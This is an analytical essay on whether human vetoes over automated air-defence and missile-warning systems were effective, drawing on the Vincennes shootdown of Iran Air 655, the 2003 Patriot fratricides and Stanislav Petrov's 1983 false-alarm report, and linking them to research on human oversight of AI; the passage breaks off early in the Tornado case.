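# Human vetoes over automated combat systems: USS Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and Stanislav Petrov

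## Formal and effective vetoes, and how Aegis, Patriot and Oko worked

Air defence and missile-warning systems sort radar and satellite data far faster than people can, and armed forces generally keep a person between the computer's output and any action taken on it. Three cases tested that arrangement. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, during a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down with about 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, reported that a satellite warning of American nuclear missiles in flight was false.

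In each case somebody had, or appeared to have, the power to say no. That power could be a formal veto, an effective veto, or both. A formal veto is recognised authority to stop, or withhold approval from, what a system is about to do, and it can be confirmed by reading the unit's orders. An effective veto is one whose holder would tend to refuse when the system is wrong and accept when it is right, and whose refusal changes the outcome. Orders alone cannot make a veto effective. A person can also have influence without a formal veto. Petrov had no formal veto over a Soviet launch, but his report may have affected the chances of one.

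A veto is therefore effective if the person would have answered differently had the machine been wrong, and if a refusal would have stopped anything. The first condition can be tested by comparing the probability that the person refuses when the system is wrong with the probability that they refuse when it is right. For an operator who approves everything, both probabilities are zero, so the approval gives no information about what is in the sky. The same is true of an officer who refuses everything, for whom both probabilities are one, even though that officer will look like a hero when an alarm is false.

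The test therefore concerns how a person is disposed to act, but history records only one night or one morning for each person. A single correct refusal or mistaken approval does not prove whether a veto was effective, since even a careful person with good evidence will sometimes be wrong. We can examine what information the person had, what they would have seen if the facts had been different, and where a refusal would have gone. On Vincennes, the computers held correct data but the crew's spoken reports were wrong, so "the machine" that the captain had to be able to doubt was the whole chain of equipment and people reporting to him.

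*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in running AI systems, draws a similar distinction between a person who is a necessary link in every decision and one who stands outside the process and can step in. Someone who must click "approve" each time but exercises no judgement is a necessary link but not an overseer. The taxonomy also reserves the word "oversight" for the outside position. This fits weapons rather poorly, because a captain who has to turn a key before anything fires is a necessary link but can still exercise good or bad judgement.

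Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the military version of the problem, drawing on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on American air defence. US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders were content to consider the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice. Bode (2021), in *Air defence systems set problematic precedents*, draws on a study of 28 air defence systems with Tom Watts to argue more broadly that decades of automation have gradually eroded meaningful human control.

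### From detection to launch

It helps to break a decision to fire into five steps, because automation rarely takes over all of them at once.

Detection is noticing that something is there. The system then opens a track, a running record of one object with a number, position, speed and label. Classification is deciding what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. Identification is deciding whose it is and whether it is hostile. Authorisation is the decision to shoot under the rules of engagement, which set out when a unit may or must fire. Launch is the mechanical step that follows.

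| Step | Aegis on Vincennes | Patriot | Oko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automatic, by radar | Automatic, by radar | Automatic, by infrared sensors on satellites |
| Classification | Crew | Automatic | Automatic: launch or no launch |
| Identification | Crew, with automatic radio queries and a few preset rules | Automatic radio query; crew could add outside information | Duty officers checked the alarm |
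| Authorisation | Captain or tactical action officer | Operator, or automatic unless the operator intervened | Outside the system |
| Launch | Crew, by a series of buttons and a key | Automatic after authorisation | Outside the system |

The boundaries in the table are less clear in practice. In Hawley's chart of the Patriot decision cycle, "What is it?" and "Whose is it?" both belong to the radar's first look, and humans add outside information and context afterwards. The table still shows when a person became involved. On Vincennes, people did most of the interpreting, whereas a Patriot operator became involved after a computer had labeled the track, and Petrov after a computer had sounded an alarm.

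### Approval mode, override mode and command by negation

In approval mode the weapon fires only if a person authorises it, while in override mode it fires unless a person stops it. Patriot has both, under the names "semi-automatic" and "automatic". Bertuccelli (2004) calls them management by consent and management by exception in the slides *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*. If the operator fails to act in time because they are distracted, confused or slow, the weapon holds fire in approval mode but fires in override mode.

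An operator in approval mode who authorises every engagement the computer proposes produces the same result as override mode with nobody at the console, a few seconds later. Approval mode changes what happens when the operator does nothing, but whether that helps depends on what the operator knows and is inclined to question.

Navies have a comparable arrangement between people, which the US Navy calls command by negation. A commander delegates a function in advance, and the subordinate acts without asking, assuming approval unless the commander objects. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an Australian account of the same practice, traces it to the Second World War and the years after, when radar, aircraft and then guided weapons meant that one officer could no longer stay informed enough, for enough hours a day, to make every decision personally. The article quotes American joint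 doctrine, under which the subordinate acts "without delay" while keeping the officer in tactical command informed.

This saves time, and it depends on the two officers understanding the situation in much the same way. Information, as well as actions, goes through unless the commander objects. Vincennes used both arrangements at once. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's standing orders gave authority to release weapons only to the captain and the tactical action officer, who directed the ship's fighting from the combat information centre. The missiles were therefore in approval mode. But the captain exercised command by negation over the officers who assembled the air picture, and the general who reviewed the inquiry noted that this made the captain rely even more on what they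 told him. The explicit approval to fire thus rested on reports that went forward unless somebody objected.

### Identification friend or foe

IFF (identification friend or foe) is a radio system in which a ship, ground station or aircraft sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft that receives it replies automatically. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the inquiry into the Tornado's loss, lists five modes of IFF, which can work alone or in parallel. Four of them matter for these incidents, along with an altitude report that goes with one of the four.

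Mode 1 is an unencrypted military code, and all coalition aircraft used it over Iraq in 2003. Mode 2 is also military; Airbus had never delivered an airliner with it. Mode 3 is common to civil and military aircraft, and air traffic controllers use it to follow flights by giving each a four-digit code. An aircraft replying in Mode 3 can also transmit its altitude, which goes by the name Mode C. Mode 4 is encrypted, so that an enemy should not be able to fake the reply. (American naval papers write the numbers as Roman numerals.)

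A correct Mode 4 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may have lost power, the interrogating station may not have the right codes loaded, or the aircraft may be civilian and have never carried the equipment. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee that reviewed Patriot's record in Iraq, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly there, as it had in many training exercises beforehand.

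Even when it works perfectly, Mode 4 only separates friendly aircraft from all others, so it cannot distinguish an airliner from a hostile aircraft. This limitation left a gap in the Vincennes crew's preparation. In an exercise off the Philippines in May 1988, the ship had to pick out attacking aircraft among normal air traffic and other military flights, and according to the Department of Defense investigation, Mode 4 was the main means of telling friendly from hostile. Over the Persian Gulf, the harder problem was telling hostile from neutral. Mode 3 could not settle this either, because American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft reply in Modes 1, 2 and 3 and at times follow commercial air routes, and had seen commercial carriers change codes while crossing the Gulf.

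### Aegis

Aegis is the US Navy's shipboard air defence system, which combines a long-range radar, computers, displays and missiles. In endorsing the Department of Defense investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed its advantages as range, fast reaction, the ability to follow many targets at once, and automatic sharing of data with other ships. They did not include recognising types of aircraft, which he wrote was "still a matter for human judgment". The radar operators on Vincennes could not tell how large a contact was, so they could not use size to distinguish a wide-bodied Airbus from an F-14 fighter.

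The computers applied some rules that the crew had set beforehand. Under one, the system queried aircraft by IFF every minute. Another alerted operators to inbound aircraft within certain distance ranges. A third labeled unknown objects "assumed enemy" if they were flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. An airliner climbing out of a nearby airport at under 400 knots could not trigger that rule. A data link combined tracks from several ships into one picture, which could change an aircraft's track number.

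The captain and senior officers worked from four large screens that showed each track's position, course, speed and label but could not show its altitude in real time. To find the altitude, someone had to select the track at a console and read the figure off a small text panel. IFF replies reached the crew by two routes. Replies to the computer's automatic queries were always tied to a particular track. An operator could also query by hand, using a separate indicator with a range gate, which limited replies to a chosen stretch of distance. The gate did not follow a moving aircraft, so unless the operator kept adjusting it, a reply could come from something else in the place where the aircraft used to be.

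Firing a missile from Vincennes required several human actions. An officer had to assign the target and choose a weapon at a console, another operator had to obtain a guidance radar for the missile, and someone with release authority had to approve the shot, which on the day ended with the captain turning a key. The design of Aegis did not itself require these steps. According to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, crews on the Australian destroyers that carry Aegis today can program it either to fire when a threat meets certain parameters unless a person intervenes, or to wait at set points for a human to act. Vincennes was using Aegis in the second, more cautious way.

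### Patriot

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system. A battery has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station. The station is a cabin where a tactical control officer decides on engagements and an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and above it an Air Force authority grants permission to engage. In Iraq in 2003, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board noted that they had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

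Unlike Aegis, Patriot classified the tracks it detected. Its computers compared a track's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria, and the absence of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for a hostile missile. According to MIT Technology Review, the result appeared on the operator's screen as an icon. The symbol for an anti-radiation missile already reflected the radar measurements and the missing IFF reply, so an operator who checked the same IFF result again would learn very little. The Ministry of Defence says the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide and were very broad, which made it easier for something else to fit them.

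An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the automatic mode's engagement logic was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic missile system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once it was authorized to fire, its computer more or less controlled the engagement, which was defensible given the stakes and the near-empty sky. Patriot worked lower down, in air full of friendly traffic, where misclassification was much more likely. Hawley called the logic "brittle" in those conditions because it handled clear cases but had little capacity for ambiguous ones. It also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

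For this reason, the Army's guidance when Patriot entered service in 1984 was not to use the automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for people to manage each stage of the engagement. Bertuccelli's slides give one Iraqi type a flight time of three to four minutes, and allow roughly 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify the target and another 20 to select a launcher and load data into the missile. Crews used the automatic mode against Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army was confident in it afterward. The Defense Science Board found that by 2003 the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and training taught operators to trust the software, a design that made sense for heavy missile attacks.

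Patriot operators still had several formal vetoes. They could withhold authorisation in approval mode or halt an engagement in override mode, and Hawley's chart also shows that they could abort a missile already in flight. A launcher on standby would not fire, even with the control station in automatic mode.

### Oko

Oko was the Soviet Union's satellite system for detecting missile launches, and in 1983 it had only just joined the country's strategic command network. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they had risen above the horizon, which left leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide what to do. Satellites that detected the launch itself might extend that to 30 minutes.

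Oko used nine satellites in long elliptical orbits to watch the American missile fields in turn. Their infrared sensors detected the hot gases in a missile's plume. Sunlight reflecting off the Earth is also bright in the infrared, so the designers had the satellites view the fields at a grazing angle. The reflected light then had to cross a great deal of atmosphere, which absorbed much of it. Oko's computers analyzed the sensor data and raised the alarm if it indicated a launch.

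Petrov's centre had to validate such alarms and forward them to the main early-warning command post. Oko controlled no weapon, so the terms approval mode and override mode do not really describe this job. The duty officer gave a judgement for others to use, and it is uncertain how much depended on it. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may also have gone straight to the General Staff, because Petrov's later account suggests that the staff were calling him for more information. They also describe the launch authority arrangements of the time as unclear. If the generals already had the alarm, Petrov could not have kept it from them by withholding validation, but they might still have believed him over the computer.

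### What an effective veto may need

Five conditions are plausible requirements for an effective veto. They are hypotheses, and the incidents may show that some matter less than expected.

1. Independent evidence: the person has information bearing on whether the machine is right that does not come from the machine's own judgement.
2. Time: there is long enough to find that information and think about it.
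3. Willingness to doubt: the person treats a mistake by the system as a live possibility.
4. Authority: the person may refuse, and knows it.
5. A refusal that takes effect: saying no changes what happens next.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes a shorter list for people who supervise AI, with four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and intentions that fit the role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes these more plainly as the ability to influence the system, enough knowledge of the system and of what an intervention would do, the ability to act autonomously and stay attentive, and the wish to do the job well. Causal power covers much of what authority and a refusal that takes effect are meant to capture, and epistemic access includes evidence and, less directly,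 time.

Willingness to doubt has no obvious place on that list. A Patriot crew could be alert, conscientious and eager to do its duty, and have learned in training that its duty was to trust the software. Epistemic access could cover ignorance of how often the system errs, but people may know that a system is fallible and still not think of it in the minute they have to decide, so it seems better to test doubt separately.

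A similar distinction applies to evidence. It may exist somewhere in the system without reaching the person who decides, or it may reach that person without being independent, as when several operators repeat a report that began with one of them. Time is easier to measure, which may be why official accounts give it so much weight. The captain of Vincennes and the crew that fired on the Tornado each had only about a minute to decide, but the value of a second minute would have depended on what evidence they could examine.

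## Correct data that never reached the decision: USS Vincennes, 1988

Throughout the encounter, Vincennes had the evidence that could have cleared Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's computers recorded every contact's position, height, speed and IFF replies second by second, along with most of the console operators' button presses. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Department of Defense investigation, compared these records with the crew's testimony. The records show an aircraft climbing steadily along a civil airway and replying only in Mode 3, but many of the crew remembered an F-14 fighter descending toward them.

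General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed Fogarty's findings. Both thought that Captain Will Rogers had acted reasonably on what he heard, but they disagreed about whether accurate reports would have stopped him.

### What the crew expected

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate USS Stark by mistake. Commanders then revised the rules of engagement to make clear that a captain did not have to wait for somebody to shoot first. One order for ships in the Gulf read: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

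In April 1988 American and Iranian forces fought in the waters where Flight 655 later came down, and Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. On 25 June Iran moved at least one F-14 there, and F-14s flew a daily patrol from the field until 2 July. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, notes that the Navy had no intelligence of Iranian F-14s carrying anti-ship missiles, though it thought this possible. Given all this, the crew could reasonably expect that an F-14 might appear.

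The orders on identification were harder to reconcile. A ship had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and firing on it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But a task force order also required crews to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A 1986 supplement added that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, most likely by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. Under these combined orders, an airliner from Bandar Abbas could hardly show by its behaviour that it was harmless. Crist said after the shootdown that he would have the labelling order corrected.

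On the morning of 3 July, Iranian boats fired toward a Vincennes helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, headed for the boats at high speed and opened fire at 10:13 local time. Flight 655 to Dubai, due to leave at 09:50, took off at 10:17. Its route passed almost directly over the battle.

### Seven minutes and five seconds

The ranges and altitudes below come from the ship's tapes. Distances are in nautical miles, as they are throughout this section.

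| Local time | Range | Altitude | Events on Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | 900 ft | Radar detects the aircraft over the runway. An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy". |
| 10:18 | 44 miles | 2,500 ft | An operator looks for it in the airline schedule. Its track number changes from 4474 to 4131. |
| 10:19 | 40 miles | 4,000 ft | The ship sends its first radio challenge. |
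| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a Mode 2 reply and a "possible F-14". |
| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 ft | The ship tells the task force commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles. One officer suggests an airliner. |
| 10:22 | 20 miles | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire. |
| 10:23 | 14 miles | 12,000 ft | The captain begins to hear that the aircraft is descending. |
| 10:24:05 | Just under 12 miles | About 12,400 ft | The captain turns the firing key. |
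| 10:24:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship. |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits. |

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the turning of the key, but by Fogarty's count Rogers learned of a possible threat only three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. Crist put the interval at about four minutes and Crowe at less than five. According to Crist, the first thing Rogers heard was that an F-14 was closing on the ship and ignoring challenges. He therefore never considered the contact before it was labeled an F-14.

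He also spent most of those minutes dealing with the boats, which he thought were the more immediate danger. His large screen and console continued to show them. At 10:20 one of the ship's two guns jammed, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre. Crist estimated the final decision about the aircraft took less than a minute.

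### How the contact became an F-14

The identification supervisor, an enlisted operator who identified aircraft, selected the contact as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. He also queried it by hand but did not move the range gate with it, so he kept receiving replies from around the airfield while the airliner flew toward the ship. He saw a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

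Atmospheric conditions that day channelled radio signals along the surface of the sea, an effect called ducting, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have replied from farther away than usual. The Department of Defense investigation never established which aircraft it was, and Crist called this account plausible but unproven. But the airliner had no Mode 2 transponder as far as its manufacturer knew, and the computer's automatic queries, which followed its track, received only Mode 3 replies.

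The tactical information coordinator, an operator who passed details of air contacts to the rest of the team, queried the aircraft again after hearing the report and got only Mode 3. The crew kept the F-14 label because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3. Although they took a Mode 2 reply as confirmation of a fighter, they did not take its absence as a reason for doubt.

Several people also believed they had heard "F-14" from the compartment where specialists monitored foreign signals, but those specialists denied reporting it. Anyone who thought they had heard both reports would have believed that two separate sources agreed. An operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen, which now showed a person's guess next to the radar's measurements of position and speed.

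One officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Captain Rogers and his air adviser that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The investigation records no further discussion of the idea, although it was correct and based on accurate data.

The crew also had an airline schedule, and the identification supervisor checked it when the contact first appeared but did not find the flight. Cox attributes this partly to the darkness of the room, the time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late departure. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes after its scheduled time.

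The aircraft's silence was poor evidence that it was an F-14. Vincennes broadcast warnings on a military distress frequency and a civil one. The task force had briefed its ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. The warnings on the civil frequency were addressed to an "unidentified aircraft" at a given course and speed, and a pilot might not have realised they were for him. Fogarty thought the pilot, who was climbing out of the airport and talking to two sets of controllers, was probably not listening to that frequency at all. Vincennes could not easily try another channel, since it had one radio for the civil band and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour.

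### Why the crew reported a descent

Until about 10:23:45, the ranges and altitudes going to Captain Rogers over the internal voice circuit were correct. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The investigation estimated that these reports began 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. During the gun battle, the coordinator had been using every gap on the circuit to remind the senior officers about the aircraft, and toward the end he was reportedly shouting.

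Fogarty could not explain the difference between the tapes and the testimony, so he asked for a Navy psychiatrist and physiologist. Drawing on their advice, he suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the coordinator became convinced that an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit that belief. The coordinator also considered the officer at the ship's air defence console weak and inexperienced, which may have led him to take charge. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed. Their diagnosis was based on testimony, and Fogarty worded the finding cautiously. A later section covers the laboratory evidence on whether stress and expectation have such effects.

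Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator may have confused range with altitude, or read out ranges that listeners took for altitudes. Some of the testimony fits this. Crist wrote that people reported the aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate a listener would infer from mistaking "eleven, ten, nine" miles for thousands of feet. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but its recorded altitude at that range was 12,950 feet.

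Rogers came to believe something else. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, set out his explanation on the basis of interviews with him. It depends on how ships share tracks over a data link:

1. Vincennes detected the airliner and gave it track number 4474.
2. Another frigate, USS Sides, detected the same aircraft and reported it over the link as 4131.
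3. Aegis recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft and kept the number 4131. It did not alert anyone to the change.
4. A destroyer, USS Spruance, happened to give the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship passed that track on to Vincennes.
5. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number, got the A-6, and answered that it was fast and descending.

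The tapes confirm that the airliner's track number changed and that its old number, 4474, was reused for a different aircraft, an A-6. They also show that an operator on Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds during the minute beginning at 10:22. The A-6 then carrying that number was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, and the ship's written report gave 445. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit it, so the remembered speeds are much closer to the A-6's.

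That is the best evidence for Rogers's explanation, but the same people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced a similar memory to the airliner's fall, which brought it to that height 33 seconds after the first missile struck. The crew had watched this descent on their displays, and at least one of them seems to have remembered it as happening before the launch. Their memories of the high speeds could have arisen in the same way.

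The timing is a bigger problem. The A-6's track left the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, no later than about 10:23:45, which is roughly when the false altitudes began on the captain's circuit. A mix-up over numbers could explain why some operators recalled an earlier descent, between 25 and 20 miles, but it cannot easily explain a series of reports in the final half-minute. The operator would also have had to overlook a range of 110 miles on the display. Nobody recorded the internal voice circuit, so the captain's question and the answer are known only from memory.

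Dotterway tried to test the explanation statistically. Across 15 recorded data points, the correlation between altitude and range is −0.293 with the A-6 included and −0.997 without it. (A value of −1 would mean that altitude rose in a perfectly straight line as range fell.) Dotterway took this as evidence of a second aircraft. The difference does show that one of the points belonged to another aircraft, but that was already clear from the tapes, which recorded that aircraft 110 miles away. The correlation cannot show that anyone read the A-6's altitude aloud to the captain.

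Fogarty found that no "track crossover" occurred, meaning that two aircraft never had the same number on the link at the same time. That doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who remembered an aircraft's old number could still have asked about the wrong aircraft after the number was reassigned. Cox tells the track-number story as fact, while *The Vicennes incident*, a paper written more than five years after the shootdown, presents it as one possible explanation, and the evidence supports this more cautious treatment.

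These explanations are compatible. A wrong number may have started the talk of a descent, and confusion of range with altitude may have continued it. The expectation of an attack would explain why nobody questioned either. Whichever error came first, somebody could have caught it by selecting the aircraft and watching its altitude for a few seconds.

The captain's air adviser was in the best position to do this. He sat beside Rogers, and Crist noted that a quick look at the display in front of him would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser instead relayed the coordinator's reports. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. He was also handling the ship's radio reports to the task force commander, which Fogarty thought had reduced his ability to assess the aircraft for himself.

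On the voyage to the Gulf, Rogers had changed the ship's battle organisation so that this officer, his best in air defence, sat next to him. This left a less experienced officer at the air defence console, and Crist thought it had removed a second check on the reports. The tapes show the less experienced officer repeatedly pressing the wrong buttons in the launch sequence. Another operator requested a guidance radar more than 20 times before the system accepted the request. Operating the equipment took up their attention, and none of the launch steps required anyone to check what the target was.

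### USS Sides

Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and followed the same aircraft. Its crew saw a steady climb and a Mode 3 reply. One crew member identified it as a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for this regular airline service. A shipmate recalled that the two of them had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described people in the ship's combat information centre yelling about a commercial aircraft.

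The captain of Sides, Commander David Carlson, also concluded that the aircraft was not dangerous. The Department of Defense investigation lists his reasons: it would not pass close to Sides, F-14s had limited ability to attack ships, it was emitting no radar signals, and there was precedent for such flights. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. Cox goes further and writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner but did not transmit this because he assumed the Aegis ship had better information. The reasons he gave the investigators would also have applied to a harmless F-14, so it is uncertain how sure he was that it was an airliner before Vincennes fired.

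In either case, Carlson had a view that conflicted with the one on Vincennes, based on a separate radar and a separate crew. Rogers received no such view from anyone else. Carlson's assumption about Aegis was correct as far as the radar went, but he had no way of knowing that the people using it were reporting something different from what it had measured.

The two ships also drew different conclusions from a similar test. According to Cox, Carlson had Sides aim a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, since a military pilot would probably have a warning receiver and react. The aircraft did nothing, another sign that it was civilian. Rogers gave the same order on Vincennes, and his air adviser thought the aircraft then veered toward Elmer Montgomery. He counted this as a sign of a threat. But the tapes show that Vincennes's crew did not manage to assign a guidance radar until after Rogers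 had turned the firing key, so the aircraft could not have been reacting to it.

### What the captain's veto consisted of

At 10:21 Vincennes told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, that it would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. His authority to refuse gave him a second formal veto, but the data link to his command ship was not working, so he had no evidence independent of what Vincennes told him.

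Rogers used his own veto a minute later. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, his air adviser, the officer he trusted most, recommended firing. Rogers already had permission from his superiors, but he declined because the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions he would have expected from an F-14. The ship held its fire, which is good evidence that his authority was real and that missing information could make him hesitate.

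The radar emissions Rogers was waiting for never came. He later explained that an F-14 could approach with its radar switched off, so their absence could delay a decision to fire but could not clear the aircraft. Meanwhile the aircraft kept getting closer. Iran's Maverick missiles could reach a ship from 13 miles, and Rogers believed that his own defences would become less effective inside 10. Crist wrote that Rogers made the decision with the aircraft at nine miles, but according to the tapes, the key was turned at just under 12 miles and the launch came at 10. Between his refusal and his decision, his crew had also told him that the aircraft was descending and speeding up.

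The Department of Defense investigation lists 16 main grounds for Rogers's decision, most of which would have applied equally to an airliner. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. It was flying straight at the ship, but Vincennes was one mile from the centreline of the airway, so any flight on that route would have done the same. It had not answered the radio. Rogers thought it unusual that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centreline, because the airliners he had watched kept close to it. But the corridor was 20 miles wide, and the ship's screen showed it as a single line.

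The Mode 2 reply and the fast descent were the strongest evidence that the aircraft was an attacking fighter and not an airliner, and both reports were false. Rogers could have checked the descent on the display at his console, but he did not usually read it because he thought his operators were better trained to interpret it. Crowe defended this by saying that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle. That is surely true in general, but Rogers would have had to check only one number for one aircraft, and the decision to shoot it down partly depended on that number.

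### Why the ship was there

Crowe attributed part of the difficulty to geography. A long-range radar gives a crew extra time in the open ocean, but little when the ship is 47 miles from an airfield. Critics of Rogers replied that he had helped put the ship in that position.

By Cox's account, Rogers took Vincennes 50 miles from its assigned station that morning. The destroyer squadron's commander countermanded the move, but Rogers turned back at full speed when the helicopter reported that boats had fired at it. The ship then crossed into Iranian territorial waters, which Cox says violated standing orders. When Less approved the attack on the boats, he did not know where the ship was. Cox thinks the boats were probably firing warning shots at the helicopter, and says they were not attacking merchant ships when Vincennes pursued them. Some officers, including captains of other ships in the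 area, thought Rogers had brought the trouble on himself by being aggressive.

The Navy originally held that Rogers had followed the rules of engagement in both the surface battle and the air engagement. Those rules prohibited entering Iranian waters except to pursue an attacker that still posed an imminent threat. Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned toward his ships. When Less asked whether the boats were leaving, Vincennes had answered that they were closing. Crowe therefore blamed Iran for starting the fight and held it mainly responsible for the deaths.

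Fogarty's full report stated that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, but the version released in 1988 left this out, and Crowe told a press conference that the ship had been in international waters. He later admitted publicly that this was wrong. Cox's account is in a sense also a concession by the Navy, since he wrote it as director of the Navy's history office.

Rogers was short of time at 10:23 partly because of decisions made earlier that morning, when he was not yet under threat from the air and had more time to consider them. The battle with the boats brought the ship under an airway close to the airport, occupied Rogers, and made an Iranian air attack seem more likely. The ship's position did not cause the false altitude reports, and it would not have made an attacking F-14 any less dangerous.

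### Would correct reports have changed the decision?

Crowe thought that the errors probably made no difference. Without the F-14 label, he argued, Rogers would still have had to assume that the contact was hostile. A missing Mode 2 reply would have meant little, because an attacker could reply in Mode 3 or not at all. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have dived on the ship. Crowe accepted that the report of a descent might have reinforced a decision that was already forming, but doubted that it was decisive. Because "the proof never came" that the aircraft was unconnected with the battle, he considered Rogers entitled to assume a link.

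Crist wrote that the last report, that the aircraft was descending rapidly and directly toward the ship, "may have been pivotal". Fogarty's findings are closer to this view, since he concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. Fogarty also called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

The rules of engagement give Crist's view some support. The label "assumed enemy" did not by itself authorise firing. Without positive identification, Rogers needed evidence of hostile intent, and a fast descent toward a ship in battle is much better evidence of that than a steady climb. His refusal at 20 miles also suggests he was still weighing the evidence. But he testified that altitude was only one of many factors, and he believed he was running out of time to defend the ship. The calmer judgement on Sides is of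 limited help here because the aircraft was not heading for that ship.

If Crowe was right, the captain's veto was weaker than it looks. Rogers would have fired even if his crew had correctly reported a climbing aircraft replying in Mode 3, so he would have treated an airliner the same as a fighter unless it turned away or answered the radio warnings. Crowe meant this as a defence of Rogers, but it implies that the standing orders and the shortage of time had largely decided the outcome before Rogers reached for the firing key. On Crist's view, Rogers could have refused to fire for the right reasons, but his crew misinformed him. The evidence somewhat favours Crist's view, though the tapes cannot show what Rogers would have done with a different report.

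On either view, Aegis had measured the aircraft's height and speed correctly, and the crew believed one another over the data on their displays, so this was not a failure to overrule a wrong machine. But the crew needed more than greater trust in the computer, because Aegis did not assess whether the aircraft was an airliner. It displayed the track under the labels that people had given it, changed the track's number without alerting them, and left the altitude off the large screens. Crowe recommended redesigning the displays so that a captain could find the crucial information without switching between screens.

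## Approval with nothing to check against: the Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The crew of Vincennes could have corrected their mistake by reading a number off a display. The Patriot crews who shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003 were looking at displays that were wrong. One showed a British bomber as an anti-radiation missile, and others showed a ballistic missile when only an American fighter was there. People took part in both launches and formally could have refused.

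### The Tornado

Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was 23:48 GMT on 22 March, or 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so accounts give both dates. The crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, had checked their IFF switches and started to descend. A Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected the Tornado and displayed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF query but got no reply. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men.

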